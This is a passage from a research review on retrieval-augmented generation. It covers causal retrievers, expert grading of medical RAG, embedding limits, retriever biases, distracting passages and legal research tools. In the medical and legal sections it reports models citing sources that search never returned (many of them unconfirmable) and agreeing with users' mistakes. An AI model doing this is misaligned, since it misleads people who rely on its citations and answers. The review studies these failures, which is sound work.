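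The second loss, which preserves ordinary similarity, is essential. Trained with only the causal loss, Cawai's DPR version found the right effect among the Wikipedia sentences 11.5% of the time, which is worse than ordinary DPR. With both losses, it did so 20.4% of the time.

The size of the gain depends heavily on the embedding model they started from. These are the top-ranked results with the 2 million Wikipedia sentences included:

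| Starting model | Cause to effect, ordinary | Cause to effect, Cawai | Effect to cause, ordinary | Effect to cause, Cawai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 16.0% | 20.4% | 17.3% | 22.3% |
| GTR | 20.5% | 21.6% | 21.8% | 21.5% |
| BGE-M3 | 22.1% | 32.1% | 21.1% | 33.6% |

GTR, an embedding model from Google, barely improved in one direction and got slightly worse in the other. BGE-M3, a newer model, improved by 10 points or more but still missed about two-thirds of the time.

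Results were also mixed on causal questions that people had actually asked. On 120 causal questions from Google searches, the BGE-M3 version put a correct passage first 15.7% of the time, up from 5.8%. On 2,415 causal questions from Bing, that rate fell from 18.1% to 15.3%. The GTR version's top ten included a correct passage for 59.4% of the Bing questions, compared with 71.5% for ordinary GTR.

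One of the test questions was "Why are clouds flat at the bottom?" DPR's first result said only that clouds are usually, but not always, flat on the bottom. Cawai's first result explained that the flat bottom is at the level where the air can no longer hold all its water as a gas. The BGE-M3 version also found the explanation, but its second result was about a rebellion against Soviet rule in Azerbaijan. That passage mentions what the rebellion caused, so training may have made the retriever favor causal language in general, though this is only one example.

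Cawai also tended to do worse on general questions. On Google questions of all kinds, its GTR version found the answer in its top passage 37.5% of the time, compared with 41.4% for ordinary GTR. Averaging the two retrievers' scores brought the rate back to 41.4%. A company using such a retriever would probably run it alongside an ordinary one.

Two of these tests allow a rough version of the comparison needed to assess the causal-structure view. Ordinary DPR put a correct passage first for 30.6% of the general Google questions but only 2.2% of the causal ones, and GTR did so for 41.4% and 7.5%. These differences are large, but the two tests also used different training data, and the grading of the general questions was more lenient because it accepted approximate matches. Repeating the experiment with the same training data and grading for both would give a fairer comparison.

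Like the other search fixes, Cawai has no way to favor a randomized trial over a cohort study. Shin and colleagues say their method is inspired by causal inference but does not estimate causal effects.

### Medical experts check the search results

Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, had 18 medical students and doctors grade each stage of a medical RAG system. The graders made 80,482 judgments on 200 questions, half from real patients' online consultations and half from practice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. A revised version of the paper covers newer models.

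For each question, the researchers had a list of must-have statements, the facts that an adequate answer needs. If a patient asks whether poison ivy is contagious, for example, one might be that the rash does not spread from person to person. Doctors had already written the lists for the patient questions. For the exam questions, OpenAI's GPT-4o extracted the statements from experts' explanations. A medical student checked some of its choices and agreed with 80.9% of those.

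The system searched a large collection that included PubMed abstracts and articles, Wikipedia, medical textbooks and clinical guidelines. Its retriever, MedCPT, was trained on logs of real PubMed searches. The experts compared each of the top 16 passages with every must-have statement for its question, making 30,784 judgments in total (1,924 statements × 16 passages). They counted a passage as relevant if it at least partly supported one of the statements, which is close to the definition of an answer-bearing passage.

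| Measure, for the top 16 passages | Patient questions | Exam questions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Must-have statements covered | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

Retrieval precision was 21.8%, or about three and a half useful passages out of 16. Retrieval recall was 40.7% of the needed information. Retrieving more passages raised recall slowly and lowered precision. The experts did not search the whole collection by hand, so some of the missing information may not have been in it.

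Kim and colleagues suggest that the evidence a doctor needs often doesn't resemble the question. An exam question might describe a patient's symptoms, while the useful passage explains how to tell two diseases apart and leaves out most of those symptoms.

This is the best evidence on how often search finds what is needed, but it covers relevance in general. The researchers did not separate causal questions from the rest, though many medical questions are causal. The grading also didn't account for the kind of study a passage came from, so a confounded study could count as relevant just like a randomized trial.

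### What happened to the answers

The researchers had GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model from Meta, answer every question with and without the retrieved passages. Both models chose citations poorly. Only 41.3% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited fewer than half of the relevant passages it had. For Llama, 43.0% of the cited passages were relevant, and it cited 27.4% of the relevant ones it had. The retrieved passages covered 40.7% of the must-have statements, but the ones the models cited covered only 30.6% for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama.

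Both models also cited sources that the search had not returned, which made up 11.1% of GPT-4o's references and 34.5% of Llama's. The researchers looked up a sample and could not confirm the existence of 13.3% of GPT-4o's and 77.2% of Llama's.

Answers were slightly worse overall with retrieval. The share free of factual errors fell from 68.0% to 62.0% for GPT-4o, or 12 fewer answers out of 200, and from 39.5% to 38.5% for Llama. This measure is strict, because one false statement makes the whole answer count as wrong. The share of individual statements that were true fell by less than two points for each model. The experts also agreed only moderately on what was factual, so small differences are weak evidence.

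Two examples show how search results got into the answers. When asked about ibuprofen, GPT-4o wrote that 400 mg was the safest single dose and cited a study that had given people 400 mg. The study measured how the body processes the drug, not which doses are safe. For the question about poison ivy, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama used some of this in its answer. The ibuprofen mistake is more worrying because a reader who followed the link would find the same drug and dose and might not notice the error.

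Kim and colleagues compared the accuracy of statements that cited relevant passages with that of statements that cited irrelevant ones. For Llama, 94.0% of statements citing relevant passages were true, compared with 85.3% of those citing irrelevant ones. For GPT-4o, the shares were 97.1% and 95.2%. This association may not be causal, because an obscure topic could make relevant passages harder to find and also make the model more likely to get things wrong.

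The comparison for missing information is better because it uses the same must-have statements with and without retrieval. Where the search had found the evidence and Llama had cited it, Llama's coverage of those statements rose from 51.9% without retrieval to 57.1% with it. Where the search had not found the evidence, coverage fell from 46.7% to 39.4%. Llama seems to have left out things it would have said without retrieval when the passages didn't mention them.

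### Rewriting the question and filtering the results

Kim and colleagues then added two steps to improve retrieval. In the first, the model answers the question without any passages, and this draft and its reasoning become the search query. A draft answer is likely to name the diseases and drugs that a useful passage would discuss, so it should be closer to that passage than the original question is. The second step is a filter, a version of Llama-3.1-8B that the researchers trained on the experts' 3,200 relevance labels. It removes any of the top 256 results that don't seem to contain needed information.

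The researchers tested both repairs together on 2,374 questions from five medical benchmarks and 1,278 case challenges from the JAMA medical journals. The table shows the share of correct answers for five of the nine models. The researchers did not test Qwen3.5-27B on the case challenges.

| Model | Benchmarks: no retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both repairs | JAMA cases: no retrieval | Ordinary retrieval | With both repairs |
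|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.9% | 56.0% | 60.5% | 55.1% | 54.8% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66.0% | 66.7% | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-4o | 75.7% | 75.8% | 76.2% | 73.2% | 71.0% | 75.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 78.2% | 76.2% | 77.2% | – | – | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.5% | 79.9% | 81.5% | 85.4% | 80.4% | 84.4% |

The two repairs, rewriting and filtering, improved on ordinary retrieval for all nine models, and neither uses a causal graph or any other representation of causes. For Llama-3.1-8B on the benchmarks, rewriting alone raised the score 4.8 points above its level without retrieval, filtering alone raised it 3.9, and the two together raised it 6.6. These results support the better-search view.

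But retrieval helped the better models less, and it didn't help the two best at all. Ordinary retrieval lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2.6 points on the benchmarks and 5.0 on the JAMA cases. With the repairs, GPT-5.4 still scored 1.0 point lower on both than it did without retrieval, though on the benchmarks that difference could be chance. Qwen3.5-27B followed the same pattern.

The likely explanation is that these models already knew most of what the benchmarks test, so the passages had little to add and could still mislead them. Strong models may still need retrieval for new guidelines, a hospital's own rules or a patient's records, which they could not have learned in training and which few of the test questions covered. Retrieval did help with real cases for the models that could be tested on them. With the repaired system, Llama-3.1-8B's first guess matched a recorded diagnosis in 54.7%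 of 2,019 hospital dermatology records, an increase of 10.5 percentage points.

The search was still far from reliable after the repairs. Experts graded the top eight passages for 27 of the JAMA cases. The share of relevant passages rose from 41.7% to 53.7%, but the number of cases with no relevant passage also rose, from five to six. Rewriting can make a search worse if the draft answer is wrong. In one case, the model's draft favored parvovirus infection in a sick child, so the search targeted parvovirus and found nothing on ehrlichiosis, the tick-borne disease the child actually had. The same thing could happen with a causal question. If a model's draft included the claim that hormones protect the heart, the search would probably favor passages that support it.

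### Is there room in an embedding?

The right passage often ranks too low, possibly because an embedding is too small to represent every connection between questions and passages.

Suppose each embedding has two numbers, and the embeddings of four passages point north, east, south and west. A question pointing northeast is closest to the north and east passages. But no question can have the north and south passages as its two closest, because turning toward one means turning away from the other. If the north passage were a cohort study and the south passage a trial that contradicted it, a system that retrieved only two passages could never give the model both.

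Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, proved a general version of this. Suppose a collection has n passages and a search system must be able to return every possible set of k of them. Suppose also that the lowest-scoring passage in the set must beat every other passage by at least 2γ, so that small errors don't change the result. Each set then needs its own question embedding, and these embeddings have to be a certain distance apart. Only a limited number fit, which means that the number of entries in each embedding, d, must satisfy

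d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of possible sets. For 100 passages and sets of two, there are 4,950 sets. With γ at 0.1, this gives log 4,950 / log 11, or about 3.5, so an embedding needs at least four numbers. For sets of 1,000 from a million passages, it needs at least 3,296, which is more than most web search systems use. But for sets of ten from a million, the minimum is only 52. A typical RAG system retrieves about that many passages and has hundreds or thousands of numbers per embedding, so this bound alone is not a problem for it.

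The researchers also built a very simple test called LIMIT. It has 50,000 short profiles of invented people and 1,000 questions, such as "Who likes apples?", each answered by exactly two profiles. The questions cover nearly every pair from a group of 46 people. Leading embedding models struggled to find even 20% of the correct profiles in their top 100 results, while keyword search found almost all of them. On a version with only the 46 profiles, the best embedding model ranked less than 60% of the correct profiles in its top two results. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which read all 46 profiles at once, answered every question correctly.

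Keyword search has the opposite weakness. When the researchers replaced the items in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", keyword search's score on the small version dropped by more than 89%, below most of the embedding models.

The theorem probably doesn't explain these failures, though. Weller and colleagues found that embeddings of 12 numbers could represent the small version perfectly when the numbers were set directly, without a language model. The real models' embeddings had far more numbers, and the models still failed.

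Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) proved in *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* that an embedding can achieve nearly the best possible margin with a length that grows roughly as k × log n, where n is the number of passages. Going from a million passages to a billion therefore increases the required length by only about half. The proof shows that good embeddings exist, but not how to train a model to produce them.

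In *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible embedding for each question in 20 search datasets, keeping the passages' embeddings fixed. On nearly all the datasets, these ideal embeddings would retrieve at least 95% of the correct passages. The question embeddings that real models produced rarely retrieved more than 50% and often retrieved less than 25%.

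Even after training on similar questions, an embedding model can miss most of the correct documents for new ones. One of the datasets' sources is BRIGHT, a benchmark of questions that need reasoning and whose correct documents often share few words with them. After training, a large embedding model found 98.2% of the correct documents for the BRIGHT questions it had trained on, but only 24.5% for new ones.

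The 95% figure is less impressive than it seems, because Wikum and colleagues used the correct answers to find the ideal positions. They had at least 768 numbers to adjust and usually only a few documents to pick out, so it isn't surprising that a good position exists. The hard part is finding that position from the words of the question. This could also be why searching with a draft answer helped Kim and colleagues, since the draft gives the embedding model a better starting point.

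### Short, repetitive and early

Embedding models also score passages higher for features unrelated to whether they answer the question. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* by building pairs of documents that differed in only one way, with 250 questions for each comparison.

The retrievers showed four such biases in tests on pairs of documents that both contained the answer. A document scored higher if it used exactly the same form of a name as the question. For instance, when the question asked about "Seyhun", a biography that called him "Seyhun" scored higher than one that called him "Houshang Seyhoun". A document also scored higher if the sentence with the answer came first, if the document ended after that sentence, or if it repeated the name from the question.

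The researchers then combined the biases. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, for example, one document repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The other said that Ubisoft published it, but in the middle of unrelated text about a town in Nigeria. All eight retrievers in this test chose the document without the answer more than 90% of the time. The best of them, trained for searches that need reasoning, chose the document with the answer in 8.0% of cases. DRAGON+, one of the strongest on ordinary questions, did so in 1.2%.

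This test was deliberately unfair, since few real documents have one useful sentence among eight irrelevant ones. When two documents differed only in whether the opening sentence contained the answer, most of the retrievers scored the one with the answer higher. So they can detect answers, but an answer's presence often affects the score less than length, position or wording does.

These tests used simple facts, but the same biases could affect the question about hormones. A short explainer that opens with "hormone therapy" and repeats it in every sentence would benefit from all four. A chunk of trial results that doesn't name the drug wouldn't gain anything from word matching, and its main finding might come at the end.

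Differences in wording may account for some of Cawai's results too. Shin and colleagues sorted their test questions by how much wording each shared with the correct passage, and found that Cawai's advantage over ordinary retrievers was concentrated among questions with little overlap. Descriptions of an event and its cause often share few words, as with the pound and Brexit. But the same is true of the questions and documents in BRIGHT, where ordinary retrievers also do badly, and most of those questions aren't specifically about causes. The answers to causal questions might therefore be hard to find mainly because they tend to use different words from the questions, a problem many other kinds of question share.

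## How models respond to passages on the right topic that do not answer

A similarity search gives the model the k most similar passages, even when none of them contains the answer. The best response is then often to abstain, which means declining to answer or stating that the passages don't answer the question. Models frequently give a wrong answer instead.

For the question about hormones and heart disease, this could happen in four steps. First, the search ranks the cohort study near the top because it is on the same topic. Second, because the prompt includes an instruction to answer from the passages, the model treats the study as evidence about what hormones do. Third, it fills the gaps with what it learned in training, which may include other texts that describe hormones as good for the heart. Finally, it cites the study, and a reader who follows the link finds a real paper on the right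 subject. Researchers have studied each of these steps, though mostly with simpler questions.

### A score for distraction

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how likely an irrelevant passage is to draw a model into answering. They gave the model a question q and one passage p, and told it to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage did not contain an answer. The distracting effect of the passage is

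DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p)

If the model would abstain with a probability of 0.95, the passage scores 0.05 and is nearly harmless. If that probability is only 0.1, the passage scores 0.9. The score counts any answer, so a passage also scores high when the model ignores the instruction and answers correctly from memory. For this reason, the researchers mainly use the score to compare passages for the same question.

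Some of their passages came from searching Wikipedia, after they had removed any that contained the correct answer. A language model wrote the rest, which were of four types:

- **Related topic.** The passage covers something close to the question. For a question about when Abraham Lincoln was born, it gives his eldest son's date of birth.
- **Hypothetical.** The passage describes a situation in which the answer would be different, such as what couples in ancient Rome did for a fifth anniversary.
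- **Negation.** The passage mentions a wrong answer in order to deny it, for example by calling it a common misconception.
- **Modal statement.** The passage gives a wrong answer with a hedge, such as that the pyramids "may have been built" in a certain way.

On average, the modal statements were the most distracting of the four types and the related-topic passages the least. A passage that looks like an answer therefore seems more dangerous than one that only shares the question's topic. The general explainer on hormones might do little harm, but a sentence stating that hormones "may protect the heart" could do a lot, and medical abstracts contain many such sentences.

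Small models could miss even an explicit denial. One question asked which movie has the song "On the Road Again". The correct passage named *Honeysuckle Rose*, and a second passage described the song's supposed first appearance in *Smokey and the Bandit II* as a popular misconception. Falcon-3-3B, a small open model, answered *Smokey and the Bandit II*. The much larger Llama-3.3-70B had a score of 0.04 for the second passage, so it would almost certainly have abstained if given that passage alone.

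Irrelevant passages that ranked higher in the search results tended to be more distracting, and adding a reranker raised the average distracting effect of the irrelevant passages left in the top five. Amiraz and colleagues attribute this to selection. An irrelevant passage that both the retriever and the reranker rank highly probably looks a lot like an answer, so it is likely to mislead the model. Rerankers don't necessarily make answers worse overall, because they also move passages that contain the answer up the list.

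The researchers then put a distracting passage next to the correct one. They called a passage strongly distracting if it scored above 0.8 and weakly distracting if it scored below 0.2. The table shows how often three models from the same family answered Google users' questions correctly with only the correct passage, and how many percentage points their accuracy fell with a distracting passage added.

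| Model | Accuracy with correct passage only | Loss from a weakly distracting passage | Loss from a strongly distracting passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6% | 3.2 points | 11.1 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6% | 0.5 points | 6.7 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1% | 1.0 point | 5.9 points |

The strongly distracting passage lowered the scores of all seven models tested, by about 6 to 11 percentage points. The largest model's score fell the least, but only slightly less than that of a model with about a ninth as many parameters.

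Distraction can also keep a model from using what it already knows. Before any extra training, Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 12.8% of the Google questions for which no passage in the prompt contained the answer. After training on 800 other questions with highly distracting passages, it answered 32.0% of them correctly. The model probably already knew many of these answers, since the training questions were different.

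*The Intrusion Pathway* (Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) examines how this kind of interference works inside five older or smaller open models. Each prompt put an unrelated sentence before a phrase such as "The capital of Germany is". A sentence about computers lowered the model's internal score for "Berlin", partly because of a small group of attention heads. These components carry information from one part of the text to another, and when they shifted some of their attention to the added sentence, the question contributed less to the answer. Stopping about ten heads from attending to the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on average. The study was about unrelated text, though, and in the same example the on-topic sentence "The capital of France is Paris" raised the score for "Berlin".

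### When the passages are not enough

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the research paper behind Rashtchian and Juan's article, defines a context as sufficient for a question if some answer would be plausible given the information in that context.

Two of their examples show how strict the test is. If the question is which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. If the question is what sport Mia plays, and the text describes a Mia from New York who plays basketball and a Mia from California who plays volleyball, the text is sufficient because it answers the question for either Mia. Similarly, the analysis of hormone therapy by age could be sufficient for a question that doesn't give the woman's age, but the model would still need to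 report the results for each age group.

The researchers used their automatic rater to label whole datasets. It rated the supplied text insufficient for 55.4% of questions in MuSiQue, a dataset whose questions each require two to four linked facts.

Adding passages made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without passages and 52% with them. For GPT-4o, the rate went from 34.4% to 31.2%, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro from 100% to 18.6%. Some of this decrease is intended, since the passages often supplied the answer. Gemini's drop also looks exaggerated because, without passages, it abstained even on questions it could answer.

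Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller open model from Google, answered 10.2% of questions incorrectly with no passages and 66.1% incorrectly when the passages were insufficient. The questions with insufficient passages may have been harder than average, which would explain part of the increase, although Gemma could have abstained on those too.

Insufficient text often helped as well. Leading models gave correct answers in 35% to 62% of these cases. Some of these answers were lucky guesses on yes-or-no questions, and many were probably facts that the model already knew. In others, the model combined the text with something it remembered. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text included the facts that this was a video game and that Walt Disney had voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model had to work out that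 the game belonged to the Mickey Mouse series.

A model could make the faulty inference from lower LDL cholesterol to fewer heart attacks in the same way, using only the cholesterol passage in the prompt and filling in the rest from memory. To an outside observer, this would look just like the successful inference about Mickey Mouse.

A system that always abstained when the text was insufficient would therefore lose many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead used the sufficiency label and the model's own estimate of its confidence to predict wrong answers, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was high. This raised the share of correct answers by 2–10% among the questions the system answered. Training models to write "I don't know" worked less well, as the trained models still gave wrong answers more often than they abstained.

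### Real cases that do not apply

Law resembles medicine more than trivia does, because a court ruling can be real and on topic without applying to the question. It might come from another state or a lower court, or a higher court might have overruled it.

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) tested three commercial legal research tools that use RAG. They registered their 202 questions with an outside body beforehand, ran them between March and May 2024, and graded the responses by hand. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. It counted as incomplete if the tool refused to answer or gave no source for its main claims.

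| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

Retrieval probably did help, since GPT-4 without any documents hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). The questions were deliberately difficult, so these rates don't show how often the tools fail in everyday use. But they are far from the "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" that LexisNexis had advertised, though that claim could be literally true if it means only that the links lead to real documents.

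Many of the errors involved real documents that did not apply:

- When asked about the "undue burden" standard in abortion cases, Lexis+ AI applied the rule from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. It cited a different case, still valid, that described *Casey*.
- Lexis+ AI presented a rule on searching vehicles as current law and cited the very case that had overturned it.
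- It described a Missouri law against sleeping on state-owned land and cited the decision that had struck the law down.
- For a question about deadlines in bankruptcy court, it used a case about deadlines in tax court.

In the second and third examples, the error may come partly from how similarity search works. A court that overturns a rule has to describe it, so its decision will contain text very similar to a question about that rule. Medical papers could cause the same problem. A trial report that contradicts earlier observational studies usually summarizes them in its introduction, and a search could return that summary without the trial's results.

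Magesh and colleagues call a correct answer "misgrounded" if it cites a source that doesn't apply, even if the model repeats the source accurately. This standard is stricter than Rashkin and colleagues' "According to P, s" test, which such an answer could pass. It also takes much more work to apply, because the grader must know which courts bind which others and what has happened since the ruling.

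### Whether the search or the model is at fault

The researchers compared each hallucinated response with the documents the tool had listed and judged what had contributed to the error. An error could have more than one cause.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Source did not apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
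| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Westlaw often found useful documents and then misread them. In one case, the court had reported a statement by the defendant, the company behind the online game *Second Life*, and Westlaw attributed the statement to the court itself. Lexis+ AI had more trouble finding the right documents. For example, when asked about the "moral wrong" doctrine, it retrieved a source on "moral turpitude", an unrelated legal term. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (Reuter, Lingenberg and colleagues) describes a related failure, in which the search takes text from the wrong document because the documents in a collection have similar structures.

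Two later studies came to opposite conclusions about the main cause. Kim and Lee (2025), in *Where Does Legal AI Fail?*, compared the models' answers with those of government experts on 1,039 questions that Korean citizens had asked their finance ministry. They attributed about 72% of GPT-4o's errors to misinterpreting the law and 27% to retrieving the wrong law.

Those shares are doubtful. GPT-4o itself assigned the causes, and its instructions included the question and the two answers but not the retrieved documents. For about half of the questions, the search had also found none of the laws that the experts cited, even in its top 200 results, so 27% seems low.

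Kim and Lee also report that finding more of the relevant laws made the answers worse, but the link with correctness was statistically significant in only two of their twelve setups. The model received 20 documents every time, so finding more of the relevant laws in the top 200 did not give it more to read. Their finding about ranking is more convincing. When the relevant laws ranked higher in the top 20, GPT-4o gave fewer definitely wrong answers in all six of its setups. This suggests that a reranker's benefits can outweigh the harm from the more distracting irrelevant passages that Amiraz and colleagues found.

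Butler and Butler (2026), in *Legal RAG Bench*, blame wrong answers on the search. They wrote 100 questions about criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria and tested every combination of three embedding models and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With the best embedding model, 94.0% of answers were correct, compared with 76.5% and 74.0% for the other two. Switching the language model changed the result by only 1.6 points. Butler and Butler disclose that they founded the company that makes the best embedding model.

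Their test left out much of what had caused problems for the commercial tools. All the passages came from one guide for judges on the criminal law of a single state, so the search had little chance of returning a ruling from the wrong jurisdiction. They also define errors in a way that favors blaming the search. If the search misses the right passage and the model gives a wrong answer based on another one, they count a retrieval error. It would be equally accurate to blame the model for not abstaining, and a developer could prevent the error at either stage.

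### Do newer reasoning models resist distraction?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which gives them a chance to identify a passage that doesn't help answer the question. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven such models from 2025. For each question, they had a language model write a misleading passage that resembled the question but did not help to answer it. The table shows the models' accuracy on three question-answering datasets before and after this passage was added.

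| Model | MultiHop-RAG | MuSiQue | SealQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0% → 33.0% | 87.3% → 37.4% | 65.6% → 64.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% → 63.3% | 80.0% → 67.2% | 60.4% → 41.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0% → 72.4% | 85.0% → 64.3% | 60.4% → 37.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 75.8% → 29.0% | 70.0% → 16.2% | 52.8% → 31.7% |

A random unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by at most 3 points on any of these datasets, so its large losses came from text that resembled the question. Oddly, Gemini lost about 50 points on two datasets and almost nothing on the third, where DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b had their largest losses. The results may depend heavily on how each passage was written, and passages written to mislead could lower scores more than passages an ordinary search returns.

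The paper's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, depends partly on how Lee and colleagues averaged the scores from 11 tests. They used the harmonic mean, which gives the lowest scores the most weight. For the model with the 80% drop, an ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%.

Letting the models use search and other tools raised their scores on clean questions but lowered them when the misleading text was present. Accuracy also fell as the models' reasoning got longer, though this may be because harder questions lead to longer reasoning. Rewarding Qwen3-4B during training for identifying the useful information in its prompt improved its accuracy with misleading passages by only about 3 points on each of the three datasets.

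Reasoning models may also be worse at abstaining. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that seven reasoning models were worse than people at recognizing questions that lacked necessary information. They also had a wider gap between how well they answered and how well they abstained than ordinary versions of the same models. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) suggests a possible reason, which is that training for reasoning often assumes that every problem has a valid solution. Neither study was about retrieval.

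Results for the newest models are somewhat encouraging but mixed. In Butler and Butler's test, between 92% and 96% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers stayed within what its passages supported, across all three embedding models used for search. For GPT-5.2, the figure was 97% with the best embedding model but 82% and 87% with the other two, so it seems to have invented more when the passages were poor. In Kim and colleagues' medical tests, ordinary retrieval still lowered the score of GPT-5.4, a later model. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test based on Canadian case law, the retrieved documents did not support 8–29% of the claims in the answers.

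So distraction still happens, but we can't tell from these studies whether it has decreased, because none of them tested several generations of models on the same distracting passages. Repeating Amiraz and colleagues' test on current models would be an easy way to find out.

### From facts to causes

Most of these experiments use factual questions, such as who voiced a character or which movie a song appears in. *MUDDLE* (2026) notes that earlier work on distracting text used short passages on general subjects. The legal questions are harder, but they are mostly about what the law is. Applying these results to causal questions assumes that a model treats a passage reporting an association much as it treats one giving the wrong movie title.

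This seems plausible, because both offer something that looks like an answer. But a passage about Lincoln's son doesn't contain Lincoln's date of birth, and a careful reader can see that it is missing. The article on the cohort study does contain an apparent answer, that therapy "reduced the risk". A model told to abstain only if the passage contains no answer would be following its instructions if it repeated this claim. The passage would get a high distracting-effect score, but only if someone had already judged it irrelevant, which requires knowing about confounding. Amiraz and colleagues could use an answer key to make that judgment.

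Causal questions could therefore be harder for models than these tests suggest, but some could be easier. A model that has read about the Women's Health Initiative trials might recognize the problem with the cohort study and correct for it, which it couldn't do for an obscure drug with no trials. So we can't use the loss of 6 to 11 points to estimate how often a model would be misled about causes. A direct test would give models the cohort study alone, the trial alone and then both together, and tell them to abstain if the evidence cannot show what the treatment does.

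## Whether better search solves the problem without causal methods

If better search is enough, ordinary improvements should get the hormone trial and the analysis by age to the model, even if the system doesn't represent causes. Kim and colleagues found partial support for this when they tested question rewriting and result filtering on medical questions. Other researchers have taken these methods much further, but mostly on questions that are hard to search for whether or not they are about causes.

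### What each repair fixes

The repairs change different parts of the search, so one can fix an error that another can't.

| Repair | How it works | What it could do for the hormone question |
|---|---|---|
| Query rewriting | A language model rewrites the question before the search | Add words such as "placebo" and "randomized" |
| Hybrid search | The system combines keyword and embedding scores | Match the exact word "placebo", and also match "estrogen" to "hormones" |
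| Reranker | A slower model reorders the first results | Move the trial up, if the first search returned it |
| Reasoning-trained retriever | Developers train the embedding model on questions that need reasoning | Score the trial above the general explainer |
| Repeated search | The model reads the results and writes new queries | Notice that there is no trial and ask for one |

Hybrid search won the causality contest in 2021, and the first three repairs are now common. The fourth repair needs special training data. In *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, Zhao, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn short search queries into long, realistic questions and write an answer to each. The model split the reasoning behind most of the answers into two or three parts. It then wrote one useful passage for each part and an equal number of "hard negatives", which share the question's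 topic or wording but leave out what the answer needs. Training moves the question's embedding toward the useful passages and away from the hard negatives.

This method trains against distracting passages, so it addresses the problem directly. For the hormone question, the general explainer would be an obvious hard negative, but the cohort study would be one only if the model writing the examples rejected passages because of confounding.

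### Searching for the hormone trials in steps

Suppose a system with the five hormone passages can search more than once. It first searches with the original question and gets the explainer, the cohort study and the cholesterol passage. From these, the model identifies that the women in the cohort study chose whether to take hormones, so it searches for "heart attacks in randomized placebo-controlled trials of hormone therapy" and finds the Women's Health Initiative passage. That passage gives an overall result for women aged 50 to 79, so the model searches for results by age and finds the last passage.

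Retrieval recall rises from 0/2 to 1/2 to 2/2. The model can now answer that oral hormone therapy did not prevent heart attacks in the trials overall, and report the results by age group.

The toy embeddings from the start show how a new query can help without changing the passages or the formula. The question was at (3, 4), the general page at (4, 3) and the trial passage at (0, 1). Suppose the second query is mostly about heart attacks, so it is at (1, 4). Its vector has length √17, or about 4.12.

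| Passage | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the second query |
|---|---|---|
| On-topic, no answer | 0.96 | (1×4 + 4×3) / (4.12×5) = 0.78 |
| Answer-bearing | 0.80 | (1×0 + 4×1) / (4.12×1) = 0.97 |

The trial now ranks first. Similarity search could already find it, but only with a query more similar to the trial.

### A benchmark where relevance takes reasoning

*BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues, tests whether search systems can find documents that are useful for a question without closely resembling it. Its 1,385 real questions come from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, the programming site LeetCode and math competitions. For a StackExchange question, the correct documents are web pages that people linked to in their answers. For a math problem, they can be theorems needed for the solution. For one question, a correct document is about the Baader–Meinhof phenomenon,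 the feeling that something is suddenly everywhere after one first notices it. A person who asks about that feeling probably doesn't know its name.

The StackExchange part also includes distracting passages. Annotators searched Google for pages that covered the same topics as the questions but lacked the information needed to answer them.

BRIGHT scores systems by nDCG@10, which gives more credit for correct documents near the top of the first ten results. *DecisionRank* (2026) defines it as

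nDCG@10 = (1 / IDCG@10) × Σᵣ gᵣ / log₂(r + 1)

Here gᵣ is the relevance of the document at rank r, which in the simplest case is 1 or 0. The sum runs over ranks 1 to 10, and IDCG@10 is the same sum for the best possible order. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100.

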